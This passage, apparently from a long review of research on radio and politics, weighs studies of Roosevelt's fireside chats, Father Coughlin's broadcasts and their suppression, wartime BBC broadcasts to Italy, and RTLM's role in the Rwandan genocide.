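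Jaremski and colleagues see this as evidence that depositors paid more attention to what regulators did than to Roosevelt's assurance that a later bank had "exactly the same status" as one that opened on Monday. I think that is a little unfair to Roosevelt. He was referring to banks that opened on "subsequent days", but the late group in the study opened weeks or months afterwards. A listener could have believed him and still avoided a bank that was closed until May. The study also explains which banks received the money better than it explains why people returned their cash to banks at all. Jaremski and colleagues think Roosevelt's presentation of the plan was probably necessary to restore confidence, though they did not test this.

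Other measures also helped keep money in the banks or bring it back. Emergency rules required banks to refuse withdrawals they believed were for hoarding. The Federal Reserve had threatened to publish the names of people who did not bring back their gold, and people returned $370 million in gold coin and certificates between 4 and 15 March, some of it before Roosevelt spoke. Newspapers printed the speech the next morning, so people without radios soon knew what he had said.

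The closure, the law and the speech all reached the whole country within a week, so national totals cannot separate their effects. Comparing places with many radios to places with few might separate them, as a similar comparison did in Germany. Pedemonte wanted to make this comparison but could not, because the weekly figures on bank payments are missing for the weeks around the closure. There seems to be no estimate of how much of the $1.18 billion would have come back without the broadcast.

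Radio probably made some difference by helping depositors coordinate, since people who heard Roosevelt knew that much of the country was listening too. A newspaper could print the same promises, but its readers could not be as sure that everyone else had read them by Monday morning. This is an effect of the medium itself, although it depended on Roosevelt having something credible to announce.

### What later chats did to spending and votes

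Pedemonte tested the effect of the chat of 28 April 1935, in which Roosevelt promoted public jobs for the unemployed and the Social Security bill. He compared weekly bank debits, which record money leaving accounts and closely follow department-store sales, in about 260 cities before and after the chat. Where the share of households owning a radio in 1930 was 15 percentage points higher, debits rose roughly 3% more over the following weeks.

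Spending had not been growing faster in cities with more radios in the three months before the 1935 speech, and newspaper circulation showed no similar effect. The two chats of 1934, in which Roosevelt mainly defended existing policies, produced no measurable change in spending. So listeners seem to have responded to news about their own future security, not just to hearing a president they liked. But the 1935 result rests on one speech, the study had no record of who listened, and some other speeches that contained announcements gave noisier results.

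The evidence on votes is weaker. Pedemonte found that between 1932 and 1936, Roosevelt's vote share rose about two percentage points more in cities where radio ownership was ten points higher. This comparison controls for differences between states but for little else. Industrial workers and Black voters in northern cities were moving to the Democrats partly because of relief payments, jobs and new union rights, and many of those cities had a lot of radios. The estimate lacks two of the German study's safeguards, the use of terrain and a placebo test. It also combines the effects of Roosevelt's talks with those of his opponents' speeches.

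### How listeners gained attention from politicians

Radio can affect politics without changing anyone's opinion of a party. In *Radio's Impact on Public Spending*, Strömberg (2004) asked whether politicians treat people better when those people can find out what politicians are doing. He found that American counties with many radio listeners received more relief money under the New Deal.

Suppose a governor has a fixed sum to divide between counties and wants to win votes. In simplified form, Strömberg's model says that

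votes gained from an extra dollar = chance that a resident hears about it × chance that the resident votes × chance that the resident is undecided × value of the dollar to the resident.

If two counties are equally poor but 60% of people hear about the money in one and 30% in the other, the first dollar wins twice as many votes in the better-informed county. A governor keeps moving money there until its residents value another dollar only half as much as residents of the other county do. Before radio, a promise to farmers who had no daily newspaper would have won few votes because few would have known about it.

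Strömberg studied the Federal Emergency Relief Administration, which distributed $3.6 billion between 1933 and 1935, when all levels of American government together spent around $12 billion a year. At its peak it supported about 16% of the population. Washington gave the money to the states, and governors passed it on to local relief offices. This let Strömberg compare counties within the same state. He used the 1930 census to see how many households in each county had a radio, and controlled for unemployment, income, wealth, education, race and other differences.

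The working paper *Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending* (Strömberg, 1999) reports that each additional percentage point of radio ownership brought a county 0.62% more relief money. A county where 40% of households had a radio would have received about 12% more than a similar one where 20% did. Most of the effect, 0.55 of the 0.62, came directly from radio ownership. The rest came through turnout, since each point of ownership raised turnout by about 0.11% and each 1% rise in turnout brought about 0.59% more money. Each additional percentage point of illiteracy reduced a county's relief money by about 2%.

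Prosperity does not seem to explain why counties with more radios got more relief. Prosperous counties got less relief, and controlling for income and wealth made the link with radio clearer. It is harder to rule out that counties with more radios had better-organised relief offices or more active local politicians. Pedemonte notes that Strömberg's published article also used woodland, which weakens radio signals, to predict radio ownership. This helps, but heavily wooded counties also had different farms and jobs.

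Neither side of this debate fully explains the result. Radio had this effect because of its reach, particularly in the countryside and among people who read little, and it did not matter much whether the broadcasts favoured Democrats or Republicans. But radio has this effect only if listeners can vote against a governor who neglects them. After March 1933, listeners in a German district with good reception could not vote out the government.

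Radio also gave more political influence to people who could afford a set, while leaving some of the poorest further behind. If a state's budget is fixed, more money for one county means less for another. The places that received less had few radios and many people who could not read. In 1930, only 5% of households in Mississippi had a radio, compared with 63% in New Jersey, and southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting.

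### How pluralistic American radio was

American broadcasting in the 1930s was pluralistic compared with Germany's. Nobody had a monopoly, and owners disagreed with one another about Roosevelt. But the networks dominated. The FCC found that NBC and CBS together controlled more than 85% of the country's night-time transmitting power in 1938. Many stations outside the networks were weak or broadcast only by day.

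The commissions that handed out frequencies had helped produce this concentration. They favoured well-equipped commercial stations with large audiences and turned down many applications from small towns. The media scholar Bill Kirkpatrick gives the example of Jeannette and Greensburg, Pennsylvania, whose residents had to make do with stations in nearby Pittsburgh. He argues that such refusals greatly reduced the public's access to the airwaves, because local clubs and volunteers made many early programmes. In 1934 the Senate rejected a proposal to reserve a quarter of all frequencies for non-profit stations.

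Owners also had to keep the government's goodwill. The law allowed licences of up to three years, but for most of the 1930s regulators granted only six months at a time. In 1931 the Federal Radio Commission refused to renew the licence of a Los Angeles station on which the preacher Robert Shuler had attacked city officials, Catholics and Jews. The Radio Act banned censorship, but an appeals court held that the commission could consider a station's past broadcasts when deciding whether to renew its licence. In 1933 a member of the commission said that stations had a patriotic duty to refuse advertisers who defied Roosevelt's industrial codes. The commissioner had no power to order this, but an owner whose licence expired in a few months might have been reluctant to defy him.

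Radicals had little access to radio. New York had a small socialist station, WEVD, which the Federal Radio Commission had warned in 1928 to show due regard for other people's opinions. Communists could sometimes get airtime during elections, but few stations wanted them at other times. No Black American owned a station until 1949. Until 1939, the industry had no common code on selling time for controversial views, so a critic's access depended on money and on the views of individual owners. Father Coughlin had the money and enough stations willing to sell him time.

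### Roosevelt's advantage and its limits

Roosevelt had some of the same advantages as the German chancellors before Hitler. He could speak to the whole country for free, choose the time and talk without interruption, while his opponents usually had to pay. His appointees regulated the stations. By calling fireside chats public information, an American president could get more airtime than his rivals, as Papen had in July 1932, without breaking any rule on equal treatment.

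This advantage was not always enough. As president, Hoover had the same access, used it heavily, and lost the 1932 election by almost 18 percentage points. On 9 March 1937, four months after his landslide re-election, Roosevelt devoted a fireside chat to his plan to add judges to the Supreme Court. Opponents, including Democratic senators, answered him on the radio and in the newspapers, and the Senate shelved the plan in July. In a June 1938 chat, he announced that he would oppose conservative Democrats in the party's primaries. Most of those he targeted won anyway, and the Republicans gained more than 70 seats in the House of Representatives that November.

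These defeats show that a popular president with excellent access to radio could lose when his opponents had access too. Roosevelt's broadcasts competed with a rival message, which German radio largely did not face. The chats may still have had an effect, since he might have done worse without them.

I think the comparison with the Weimar governments is fair on free airtime, but it leaves out too much. The Republicans had greater access to the networks in 1936 than any German opposition party had to radio in 1932, and most newspapers supported them. The comparison with Hitler's government is much weaker, because Roosevelt could not arrest his opponents or close their newspapers, and he had to face the voters again in four years.

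It is harder to say how much the American system of broadcasting helped to limit Roosevelt. Elections, courts, a hostile press and a Congress willing to defy him would have limited him under a public broadcaster too, as Britain's experience suggests. Private ownership made it harder for the government to silence a critic with one order, but short licences let it put pressure on owners. Nobody knows how well owners would have resisted a president determined to use that pressure. The system also let company executives, whom voters could not remove, largely decide which critics to broadcast.

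## The United States: Father Coughlin and private gatekeepers

Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in the Detroit suburb of Royal Oak, began broadcasting religious talks on the local station WJR in 1926. When the Depression came, he turned to economics and blamed bankers and "international financiers" for the country's misery. CBS put him on its national network in 1930 and soon asked him to tone down his attacks. He refused, and in 1931 CBS declined to renew his contract. NBC did not sell time for religious programmes.

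Two companies had now shut Coughlin out of the national networks, but hundreds of stations had other owners. He bought an hour on Sunday afternoons from one station after another and built his own network, which his listeners paid for. In the mid-1930s he received more than 10,000 letters a day, often with a small donation enclosed, and employed over a hundred clerks to open them. Clergymen could usually get airtime free, but Coughlin preferred to buy it because he believed a speaker who paid kept control of what he said.

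By 1936 Coughlin was on 33 stations, none of them in the South. One was WLW in Cincinnati, which had federal permission to test a 500-kilowatt transmitter, at least ten times as powerful as any other in his network. Federal policy therefore helped a prominent critic of the government reach more listeners.

### From supporter to opponent

*Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang 2021) puts Coughlin's audience at 30 million a week. The figure comes from a Gallup poll of April 1938, in which 27.5% of respondents recalled listening regularly before the 1936 election. Gallup interviewed adults, and 27.5% of the country's roughly 80 million adults is about 22 million people, still a very large audience for a weekly talk about money and politics. Applying the same share to the whole population gives about 35 million.

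In 1933 Coughlin told these listeners that the choice was "Roosevelt or ruin". He wanted the government to take over the central bank and guarantee workers a living annual wage, and he fell out with Roosevelt when the administration did neither. By 1936 his slogan was "Roosevelt and ruin", and he was calling the president a liar under the control of both bankers and communists. The economist Tianyi Wang read the transcripts and classified every mention of Roosevelt. Favourable mentions fell from 66% in 1933 to none in 1936, while hostile mentions rose from none to almost 80%.

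That year Coughlin helped found the Union Party, which nominated William Lemke, a congressman from North Dakota, for president. He promised to leave the air if Lemke won fewer than nine million votes. Lemke won fewer than one million, and Coughlin stopped broadcasting after the election but was back within about two months.

### Separating Coughlin from everything else

Coughlin bought time where he expected listeners, mostly in and around the big cities of the Northeast and Midwest. Those places differed from the rest of the country in many ways that affect voting. Wang (2020), in *Technology, Media, and Political Change*, dealt with this by predicting each county's signal from transmitters and terrain, as Adena and colleagues did for Germany, and then calculating the signal it would have received if the earth were smooth. In simplified form,

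Roosevelt's vote share = state average + β × signal received + γ × signal without hills + county characteristics + other influences.

The signal a county would have received without hills measures how near it was to a powerful transmitter, and Coughlin could choose his transmitters. With that signal controlled for, β is estimated from the differences in reception that terrain happened to cause. Wang also controlled for the county's own ruggedness and altitude, since mountain people may vote differently, and for its wealth, religion, jobs, radio ownership and past votes. He left out the South, where Coughlin had no stations and few listeners.

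Three checks support the comparison. First, after Wang applied his controls, counties with a good Coughlin signal in 1936 had not voted unusually in any presidential election from 1920 to 1932. Second, 25 of the 33 stations had already carried Coughlin in 1933, when he was praising Roosevelt, so their location had little to do with his quarrel with the president. Third, Wang compared neighbouring counties in the same state whose signals would have been almost equal on a smooth earth but were quite different in practice. This gave estimates of 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points, not far below his main result. Kelly's warning about regional trends, which applies to the German work on medieval pogroms, matters less when comparing neighbours.

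Wang's most useful check on whether the medium or its control mattered was to repeat the analysis for NBC and CBS stations that did not carry Coughlin. A good signal from these stations made almost no difference to Roosevelt's vote (a fall of 0.1 points, well within the margin of error), while the estimated fall for Coughlin's stations stayed at 2.3 points. Both groups of stations used the same kind of masts and reached the same kind of sets, so the difference came from the programme.

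The American case does not allow the same before-and-after comparison as the German one, because no presidential election took place while Coughlin was campaigning for Roosevelt on the air. In 1932 he had supported Roosevelt privately but thought that a priest could not endorse a candidate. We therefore cannot tell whether the same signal first raised Roosevelt's vote and then lowered it.

### How many votes he moved

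Wang reports the effects of a one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength, roughly the difference between a county with average reception and one with better reception than five counties in six. The table shows these effects in percentage points of the 1936 vote.

| Candidate | All counties | Most Catholic quarter of counties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roosevelt | −2.4 | −3.4 |
| Landon (Republican) | +2.0 | +1.9 |
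| Others, mainly Lemke | +0.4 | +1.5 |

Coughlin asked his listeners to vote for Lemke, but most of the votes Roosevelt lost went to Landon, whom Coughlin had not endorsed. Lemke's side gained much only in heavily Catholic counties. Coughlin seems to have been far better at turning people against Roosevelt than at persuading them to vote for Lemke.

To turn votes into a persuasion rate, one has to know how many more people listened where the signal was better. Wang, in the online appendix to *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, took this from the same Gallup poll. A rise of one standard deviation in signal added 12.1 percentage points to the share of regular listeners. Since Roosevelt lost 2.4 points, about 20 of every hundred extra listeners deserted him. Wang estimated that 70.7% of people would have voted for Roosevelt if there had been no Coughlin, which gives

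2.4 ÷ (12.1 × 0.707) ≈ 28%.

By this estimate, 28% of the listeners who would otherwise have supported Roosevelt voted against him. The same calculation for the most Catholic counties gives 38%. The American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), an interview with Wang, compares the 28% with a typical range of 6 to 20% for news media.

The 28% is a rough figure, with a margin of error from about 11% to 45%. The poll recorded respondents' locations only by state, so the link between signal and listening is estimated by comparing a few dozen states. Respondents were also recalling their habits from a year and a half earlier. As in the German study, casual listeners count as non-listeners, which inflates the estimated effect per listener.

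The figure of 70.7% is also hard to believe. Roosevelt actually won 58.4% in these counties, so the figure implies that Coughlin cost him 12 points. But about 30% of the poll's respondents outside the South were regular listeners, and if 20% of them deserted Roosevelt, he lost about six points. The 12-point estimate comes from extending a straight line down to the county with the weakest signal. The persuasion rate hardly depends on this estimate, and would be 31% with a loss of six points.

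Even the smaller loss is striking, because Coughlin had no monopoly. His listeners could also hear Roosevelt on the networks, and Lazarsfeld and Merton would have expected rival messages to cancel much of his effect. His followers may have avoided those messages. Wang found that in 1939 people in states with a good Coughlin signal were less likely to follow radio news or read a daily paper. But the estimated drop for radio news is 30 percentage points, more than twice the gain in the share of people who listened to him regularly that a similar improvement in signal had produced before the 1936 election. He can hardly have caused the whole drop, so those states probably differed in other ways.

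Listeners' existing beliefs also mattered, as they had in Germany. More than 60% of Catholics told Gallup in December 1938 that they approved of what Coughlin said, a much higher share than in other religious groups. Wang says in the interview that counties with higher literacy were less affected. That fits McLuhan's idea that literacy dulls radio's effect, but these counties also had more newspapers and better schools.

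Coughlin's broadcasts came nowhere near defeating Roosevelt, who beat Landon by 24 points. Wang estimates that if reception of Coughlin had been one standard deviation better in every state, only New Hampshire would have switched to Landon. In Germany in March 1933, where the vote was closer, an effect of similar size may have decided whether Hitler's coalition had a majority.

### What lasted after 1936

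The estimated loss grew to 3.0 points in 1940 and 3.4 in 1944, when Coughlin had been off the air for four years. It shrank after Roosevelt's death and disappeared by 1972. Wang concludes that Coughlin shaped many voters' lasting view of the Democrats. That would fit his finding that Democratic candidates for the House of Representatives lost 2.3 points in 1936, about as much as Roosevelt did.

But an effect that grows after the broadcasts stop is hard to attribute to them with confidence. Many German-American and isolationist communities in the Midwest turned against Roosevelt in 1940 because of the war in Europe. Wang controls for the share of each county's population born abroad, but not for German ancestry. If the terrain happened to give such communities better reception, the war explains part of the later effect. The 1936 estimate is more trustworthy because this problem affects it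 less.

The evidence on antisemitism is weaker still. By 1938 Coughlin was printing the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery purporting to reveal a Jewish plot to rule the world, in his weekly newspaper. Wang used FBI records to find which cities in 1940 had a branch of the German-American Bund, the country's leading pro-Nazi organisation. A one-standard-deviation improvement in Coughlin's radio signal raised the chance of a branch by about nine percentage points, or nearly 12 with further controls. That effect is very large, since fewer than 6% of the cities in the sample had a branch.

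As a placebo test, Wang looked at the Friends of New Germany, the Bund's predecessor, in 1934, before Coughlin became openly antisemitic. The estimate was 3.5 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. But fewer than 2% of cities had a branch in 1934, so this estimate, like the one for the Bund, is about twice the average share of cities with a branch. The test therefore can't rule out that Coughlin's signal was better in cities where such groups were already likely to form.

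Wang also found that places with a good signal in 1939 bought 17% fewer war bonds per person in 1944. Coughlin's campaign against entering the war could explain this, but it could equally be that those places had been isolationist all along.

### How Coughlin lost the air

On 20 November 1938, days after the Nazi pogrom, Coughlin told his audience that the persecution of Jews in Germany was a defence against communism. The New York station WMCA had seen the script beforehand. According to Revolutions in Communication, a media-history site, the station protested that Coughlin had agreed to delete misrepresentations and then read them anyway. WMCA dropped him, and stations in Chicago and Philadelphia also cancelled his programme. About 2,000 of his supporters picketed WMCA in December, shouting antisemitic slogans.

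Owners had commercial as well as moral reasons to act. A Newark department store that advertised on one of Coughlin's stations told Roosevelt it had stopped extending its contract because customers were threatening a boycott.

More than 1,600 Americans wrote to the FCC about Coughlin over the decade, most of them in 1938 and 1939. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the journalist Dorothy Thompson demanded that the commission take him off the air. The commission had no power to censor, but it replied that no law required stations to accept everything offered to them. Owners whose licences were soon due for renewal had been given a fairly clear hint to drop him.

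In July 1939 the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the industry's trade body, adopted a new code. It said that stations "shall provide time for the discussion of public questions", according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Broadcasting of Controversial Issues*. Stations were to provide this time free and could no longer sell time for controversial views, except in election campaigns. Broadcasters said that otherwise only people with money would be heard. The museum adds a less noble reason, which was to avoid offending advertisers and listeners.

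The code did not name Coughlin, but everybody understood that it would affect him. JTA's *Radio Priest Facing Ban* (1939) appeared that same month, and the trade magazine Broadcasting, in *Ban on Coughlin Under Code Indicated*, called his case the first test of the rules, which took effect on 1 October. Within days the code committee ruled against both Coughlin and Joseph Rutherford, the leader of the Jehovah's Witnesses (AP, *Father Coughlin, Judge Rutherford Speeches Curbed*, 1939).

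Coughlin's remaining stations carried him until the spring of 1940. When he tried to arrange another season, almost none would sell him time. The NAB called this "a real milestone in self regulation". JTA's *N.A.B. Hails Barring of Coughlin by Radio Stations* prints a statement in which the association insisted that its headquarters had not written to or telephoned any station about him, apart from one statement by the code committee. His newspaper continued until 1942, when the government banned it from the mails as seditious and his church ordered him to give up politics or the priesthood.

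### A check on a demagogue, or a private ban

This can be seen as a success for private gatekeepers. Owners who answered to no government minister removed an antisemite from the air without a censorship law, using a rule about selling time that applied to everyone. The American Civil Liberties Union defended the code, though it might have been expected to object. Coughlin's own Detroit station had refused to let a Unitarian minister, Walton Cole, reply to him, and in JTA's *Civil Liberties Union Defends Radio Code* the Union accused Coughlin's backers of wanting a "fair advantage" through bought time. Broadcasting (1939) reported that an NAB official told some 200 people who complained that the code guaranteed listeners both sides of every controversy.

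The opposing case begins with the fact that a committee of station executives, whom no voter could remove, decided what kind of speaker the country could hear. Some broadcasters objected at the time. In Broadcasting's 1939 coverage of the dispute, one of them predicted "a solar plexus blow to freedom in this country" and more government regulation. The rule also affected many speakers who were not demagogues. The American Historical Association's *How Far Should the Government Control Radio?* (1946), a pamphlet for discussion groups, describes how it kept trade unions and cooperatives from buying time while companies continued to sponsor programmes.

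The rule also came at an awkward time, because in October 1939 Congress was debating whether to let the countries fighting Hitler buy American arms, and Coughlin was the best-known radio opponent of the change. Whether or not anyone in Washington asked for the rule, an industry that depended on federal licences was silencing the administration's leading radio critic.

The second reading is more convincing about accountability, and the first is right that listeners lost little of value. But both credit the gatekeepers with too much judgement. CBS dropped Coughlin in 1931 for attacking bankers and politicians, years before he became openly antisemitic. Dozens of station owners then sold him airtime for most of a decade, including throughout the 1936 campaign. His audience was also already shrinking when the code arrived. A 1939 Gallup survey found that about 15 million people heard some of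 his programme in a typical month, but only 3.5 million of them listened regularly.

Plural ownership let Coughlin, a demagogue, back on the air, because a speaker whom one company refused could go to another. He lost access only when the owners stopped competing for his business and acted together, so that American radio briefly behaved more like a monopoly. The NAB represented only a little over half of the country's stations, so others could still have sold him time. Almost none did, which suggests that fear of boycotts and of the FCC mattered as much as the NAB's code.

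### Partisan radio after Coughlin

Despite the code, the Presbyterian minister Carl McIntire and other anti-communist broadcasters bought time station by station in the 1950s and 1960s, building networks much as Coughlin had. McIntire was on more than 400 stations by 1964, according to the historian Paul Matzko, writing for the Cato Institute. Matzko and the economists Oliver Engist and Erik Merkus traced three of these programmes county by county. Republican candidates for the House gained almost two percentage points where the shows were new, according to *Rediscovering how mid-century conservative talk radio influenced American politics* (2024), from the data archive ICPSR. Part of the gain came from higher turnout, whereas Wang found no effect of Coughlin on turnout.

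Their method is less secure than Wang's because it relies on where the shows aired rather than on where hills blocked the signal. Stations may have been more likely to carry the programmes in places already moving to the right, particularly in the South, where white voters were leaving the Democrats over civil rights. The researchers found little sign of such a movement before the shows arrived, which makes this problem less likely.

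The FCC took a different approach from the NAB's. From 1949, its Fairness Doctrine required stations to present contrasting views on controversial issues. The Kennedy administration used regulation against the conservative networks, and McIntire's own station, WXUR, eventually lost its licence. Thornton, in *The Divided Dial*, a podcast series on talk radio, notes that fellow clergymen had led the campaign against the station, and that conservative broadcasters still remembered McIntire as a martyr decades later.

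The FCC abolished the doctrine in 1987, and in 1996 Congress removed the national limit on how many stations one company could own. Salem Communications, a Christian broadcaster, grew from 18 stations in 1994 to more than 100 by 2005, and in 1995 it began combining religious teaching with conservative political talk. McRae (2025), in *From the Pulpit to the Polls*, applied Wang's method to Salem and found that between 1992 and 1996 a signal one standard deviation stronger raised the Republican presidential vote by 0.8 percentage points, and by about 1.25 in the counties with the most evangelical Protestants. Two other evangelical networks, which campaigned less or not at all, had no measurable effect, so here too the programmes mattered more than the presence of a religious station.

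McRae puts Salem's persuasion rate at about 3%, a small fraction of Coughlin's. One of his placebo tests also supports his result less than he suggests. Salem's later signal was associated with a Republican gain of 0.65 points between 1980 and 1984, long before the stations existed in those places. That estimate is imprecise, but it is not much smaller than the effect he attributes to Salem. The two later election pairs he tested show no significant link.

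Together, these studies make it likely that partisan radio wins votes for its side, most easily among people who share the speaker's religion. They are weaker evidence about the typical political programme, because researchers chose broadcasters already famous for their influence.

Unlike Coughlin and McIntire, Salem also owns its stations, so it needs no gatekeeper's consent. McRae reports that its executives pressed hosts to be kinder to Donald Trump and that one host lost his job mid-broadcast after criticising him. The growth in the number of stations has not balanced opinion on talk radio either. Matzko (2020), in *Talk Radio Is Turning Millions of Americans Into Conservatives*, found that 12 of the 15 most popular programmes had conservative or libertarian hosts and one leaned left.

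## Wartime Italy and Rwanda: rival and successive broadcasters

Unlike American listeners, Italians under German occupation could not choose among rival domestic stations, but at night they could pick up the BBC from London. It had broadcast to Italy since 1939, and Italians called the service Radio Londra.

By the end of September 1943, the Allies held the south of Italy, and German troops held the rest of the mainland with help from Italians loyal to Mussolini. The Fascist state broadcaster, EIAR, broadcast the occupiers' account of the war. Partisans fought the Germans and their Italian supporters in small brigades that had little contact with one another or with the Allied command. The BBC sent these brigades news, encouragement and coded orders. After a bulletin, an announcer might read out a phrase such as "The hen laid an egg", which could tell one brigade that an airdrop of weapons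 was going ahead.

The Fascist government could make listening to the BBC dangerous but could not stop it. It built jamming stations, and in 1941 the penalty for listening was two months in jail, a fine of 1,000 lire and the loss of the radio. In a survey in Sicily in autumn 1943, 61% of respondents said they had listened to the BBC. That figure may be too high, because the interviewers worked for the Allied forces, who had just taken the island.

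### Sunspots and reprisals

*War of the Waves* (Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues, 2020) tested whether better reception of the BBC led to more resistance. At night, the BBC's medium-wave signals reached Italy by bouncing off the ionosphere, a layer of charged particles high in the atmosphere, so the study could not use differences in reception caused by hills, as the studies of Germany and of Coughlin did. Sunspots and the length of the night alter the ionosphere, so reception changed from month to month while the British transmitters stayed the same, and the size of the change depended on a town's location.

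The economists predicted the signal in 5,873 municipalities and tested whether resistance rose when a town's reception improved more than reception elsewhere. This rules out permanent local features, such as mountains where partisans could hide, as the explanation. Seasons are a bigger worry, since winter may have affected the fighting differently in the north and the centre. To check this, the economists replaced the real sunspots 1,000 times with those from the same calendar months in later years. Hardly any of these false signals produced an estimate as large as the real one.

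No one recorded partisan activity town by town and month by month, so the study counts the reprisals that followed it. Its source is an atlas of more than 5,500 killings and massacres by German and Fascist forces. The average town had 0.051 reprisals a month. A rise of one standard deviation in the signal, 5.4 decibels, added

0.029 × 5.4 ≈ 0.157 reprisals,

or about three times the average. That is a very large effect, but few towns can have experienced it. The 5.4 decibels include differences between north and south and between summer and winter, whereas the estimate comes from the much narrower differences that remain after removing both.

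More reprisals could also mean that German troops had become more brutal, not that partisans had become more active. Gagliarducci and colleagues therefore looked at violence unconnected with the resistance, such as killings during a retreat, and found no statistically significant effect. This check is weaker than it sounds, because the estimated effect is about twice the average for such violence, close to the figure of 2.3 times for formal retaliations, but less precise. The main result also depends on the choice of months, which run from ten months before the liberation of the provincial capital to one month after. When they added months when the front was far away, the effect shrank and was no longer significant. They expected this, because partisans had less to coordinate when the Allied armies were distant, but it means that the finding applies to the last stage of the occupation.

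### Orders or arguments

As with antisemitic broadcasts in Germany, the BBC's effect could have come from persuasion or from coordination, which here meant telling people already fighting what to do. Only current reception mattered; good reception over the previous two or four months made no difference, although a change in people's views should last longer than a month. The effect was larger in the months around liberation. It was smaller where Allied aircraft were bombing bridges, railways and other fixed German targets, perhaps because the BBC had warned partisans to keep away.

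This is good evidence that coordination mattered, but weaker evidence that persuasion did not. The method removes each town's usual level of resistance, and with it the effect of any opinions that listeners had formed since 1939. The study also found no link between BBC reception and the results of the 1946 election, but that comparison was too imprecise to have much chance of detecting one. For each extra decibel, its margin of error allows anything from a fall of about five percentage points in the Communist vote to a rise of almost six.

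The BBC's approach fit two of Lazarsfeld and Merton's conditions, because the BBC spoke mainly to people who already wanted to resist and the brigades supplied the personal contact. It had no monopoly, and the occupiers never had a complete one either, since people could hear a broadcaster beyond the occupiers' reach on the same receivers. The BBC could not take EIAR's stations from the people who ran them, but Allied soldiers did so city by city.

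The Allies put the captured transmitters straight to use. Radio Palermo began broadcasting for them from EIAR's former facilities on 6 August 1943, soon after the landing in Sicily, and stations in Bari, Naples and Rome followed. Control changed as abruptly as it had in Germany ten years earlier, and the programmes changed sides. The study cannot show whether the effect on listeners changed too. Its estimates for both EIAR and the Allied stations are small, positive and only marginally significant, and reception varied too little from month to month for a sharper test. A positive effect of Fascist radio on reprisals is also hard to interpret, since the broadcasts might have encouraged attacks on partisans or provoked more people into joining the partisans.

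### RTLM and the killing in Rwanda

In Rwanda, the government that organised a genocide used radio, and so did the government that replaced it. About a tenth of Rwandans in 1991 were Tutsi and most of the rest were Hutu. In 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army led by Tutsi refugees, invaded from Uganda. In 1993 Hutu hardliners founded a semi-private station, Radio-Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which quickly became more popular than the state's Radio Rwanda.

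On 6 April 1994 attackers shot down the president's plane, and hardliners seized the government within days. Soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least 500,000 Tutsi before the RPF won the war in July. RTLM's presenters called Tutsi cockroaches, urged Hutu to kill them and made clear that nobody would be punished for it. They sometimes named people, who were then attacked.

The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much of the violence the station caused. Like the studies of Germany and Coughlin, his relied on hills that blocked the signal in some places. He predicted the share of each village's area that could receive a signal from either of RTLM's two transmitters, and compared villages in the same commune, the next larger district, at similar altitudes and distances from a transmitter. He measured participation by the number of people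 local courts later prosecuted, which was about 77,000 for organised violence, mostly by militias, and 433,000 for violence by other civilians.

A village with full RTLM reception had 62% to 69% more prosecutions than a similar village with no reception. Few villages had close to full reception, so the national effect was much smaller. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes the participation of about 51,000 of the people prosecuted, or 10%, to RTLM. The share was 29% for militia violence and 6.5% for violence by other civilians.

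He estimates that reception within a village accounted for about 6,000 of the militia prosecutions, and reception in villages up to ten kilometres away for 16,000. He suggests that the broadcasts won over a few local leaders, who then recruited or led men in the surrounding area. But courts counted crimes where they happened, not where the killers lived, so some of these cases may simply reflect militiamen travelling between villages.

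Reception of Radio Rwanda had no measurable effect on prosecutions. The state station had eight transmitters, and hardliners now ran the state. But its broadcasts were less extreme than RTLM's, and Rwandans trusted it less. It was nearly silent on events in the first weeks, and the morning after the president's death it apparently played only classical music. This is strong evidence against the idea that radio as such drove people to kill. It also shows that a government does not gain much from controlling a station that says little and that listeners doubt.

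RTLM's effect on total violence was about half as large in communes where the share of Hutu with some primary education was one standard deviation (six percentage points) higher. Educated people could read Rwanda's independent newspapers, so access to rival messages may explain this better than any general resistance to radio.

If deaths rose in proportion to prosecutions, RTLM caused about 50,000 deaths, though Yanagizawa-Drott calls that assumption speculative. His calculation also doesn't account for what the organisers would have done without the station. That question had practical importance in 1994, when Roméo Dallaire, the commander of the United Nations force, asked other countries to jam RTLM. American officials estimated that jamming would cost about $4 million and decided against it, partly because it would have infringed Rwanda's sovereignty.

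### Straus's objections

In *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), the political scientist Scott Straus had earlier challenged the common belief that RTLM drove the genocide. His condensed version, *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, begins with reception. The killing was nationwide, but RTLM probably did not reach much of the north, south and south-west. Even its range is uncertain. A Rwandan technician told the international tribunal that the mountain transmitter was weaker than the 100-watt one in the capital, Kigali. Yanagizawa-Drott, using data from the government's broadcasting agency, gives the mountain transmitter 1,000 watts. If the technician was right, many of the villages Yanagizawa-Drott counted as having a signal did not have one.

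Straus's second objection concerns timing. Violence started early in many places that RTLM probably did not reach. Most of the killing was over by early May, but the most virulent recorded broadcasts date from mid-May onwards. The record is thin, however, as only four of the 34 broadcasts that the tribunal transcribed are known to come from the first month of the genocide, and 11 have no date.

Straus also surveyed 210 convicted and self-confessed perpetrators in 15 prisons. 85% said radio had not led them to take part, and none named it as the most important reason. They usually joined after an official or a group of violent men recruited them in person. The prisoners may not have told the truth, but those who blamed radio had more often been leaders and had committed more violence.

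These findings refute the popular image of a station that directed a nation of obedient listeners, but they are much weaker evidence against an estimate of 10%. Straus accepted that radio had a marginal effect, mostly by encouraging extremists and showing who held power. The 15% of perpetrators who said yes would be enough to produce the effect in the later study. In Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), a blog post on an early draft of that study, a political scientist found it hard to say whether Straus and the study disagreed, since Straus mainly argued that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence. Straus repeated his conclusion in a 2019 book chapter with the same title as his earlier study.

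His comparison of regions is also a poor test of Yanagizawa-Drott's result. Regions differed in their support for the dead president's party and in their distance from the rebels, and both affected when killing began. Comparing villages within one commune removes most of these differences.

### Reception and listening

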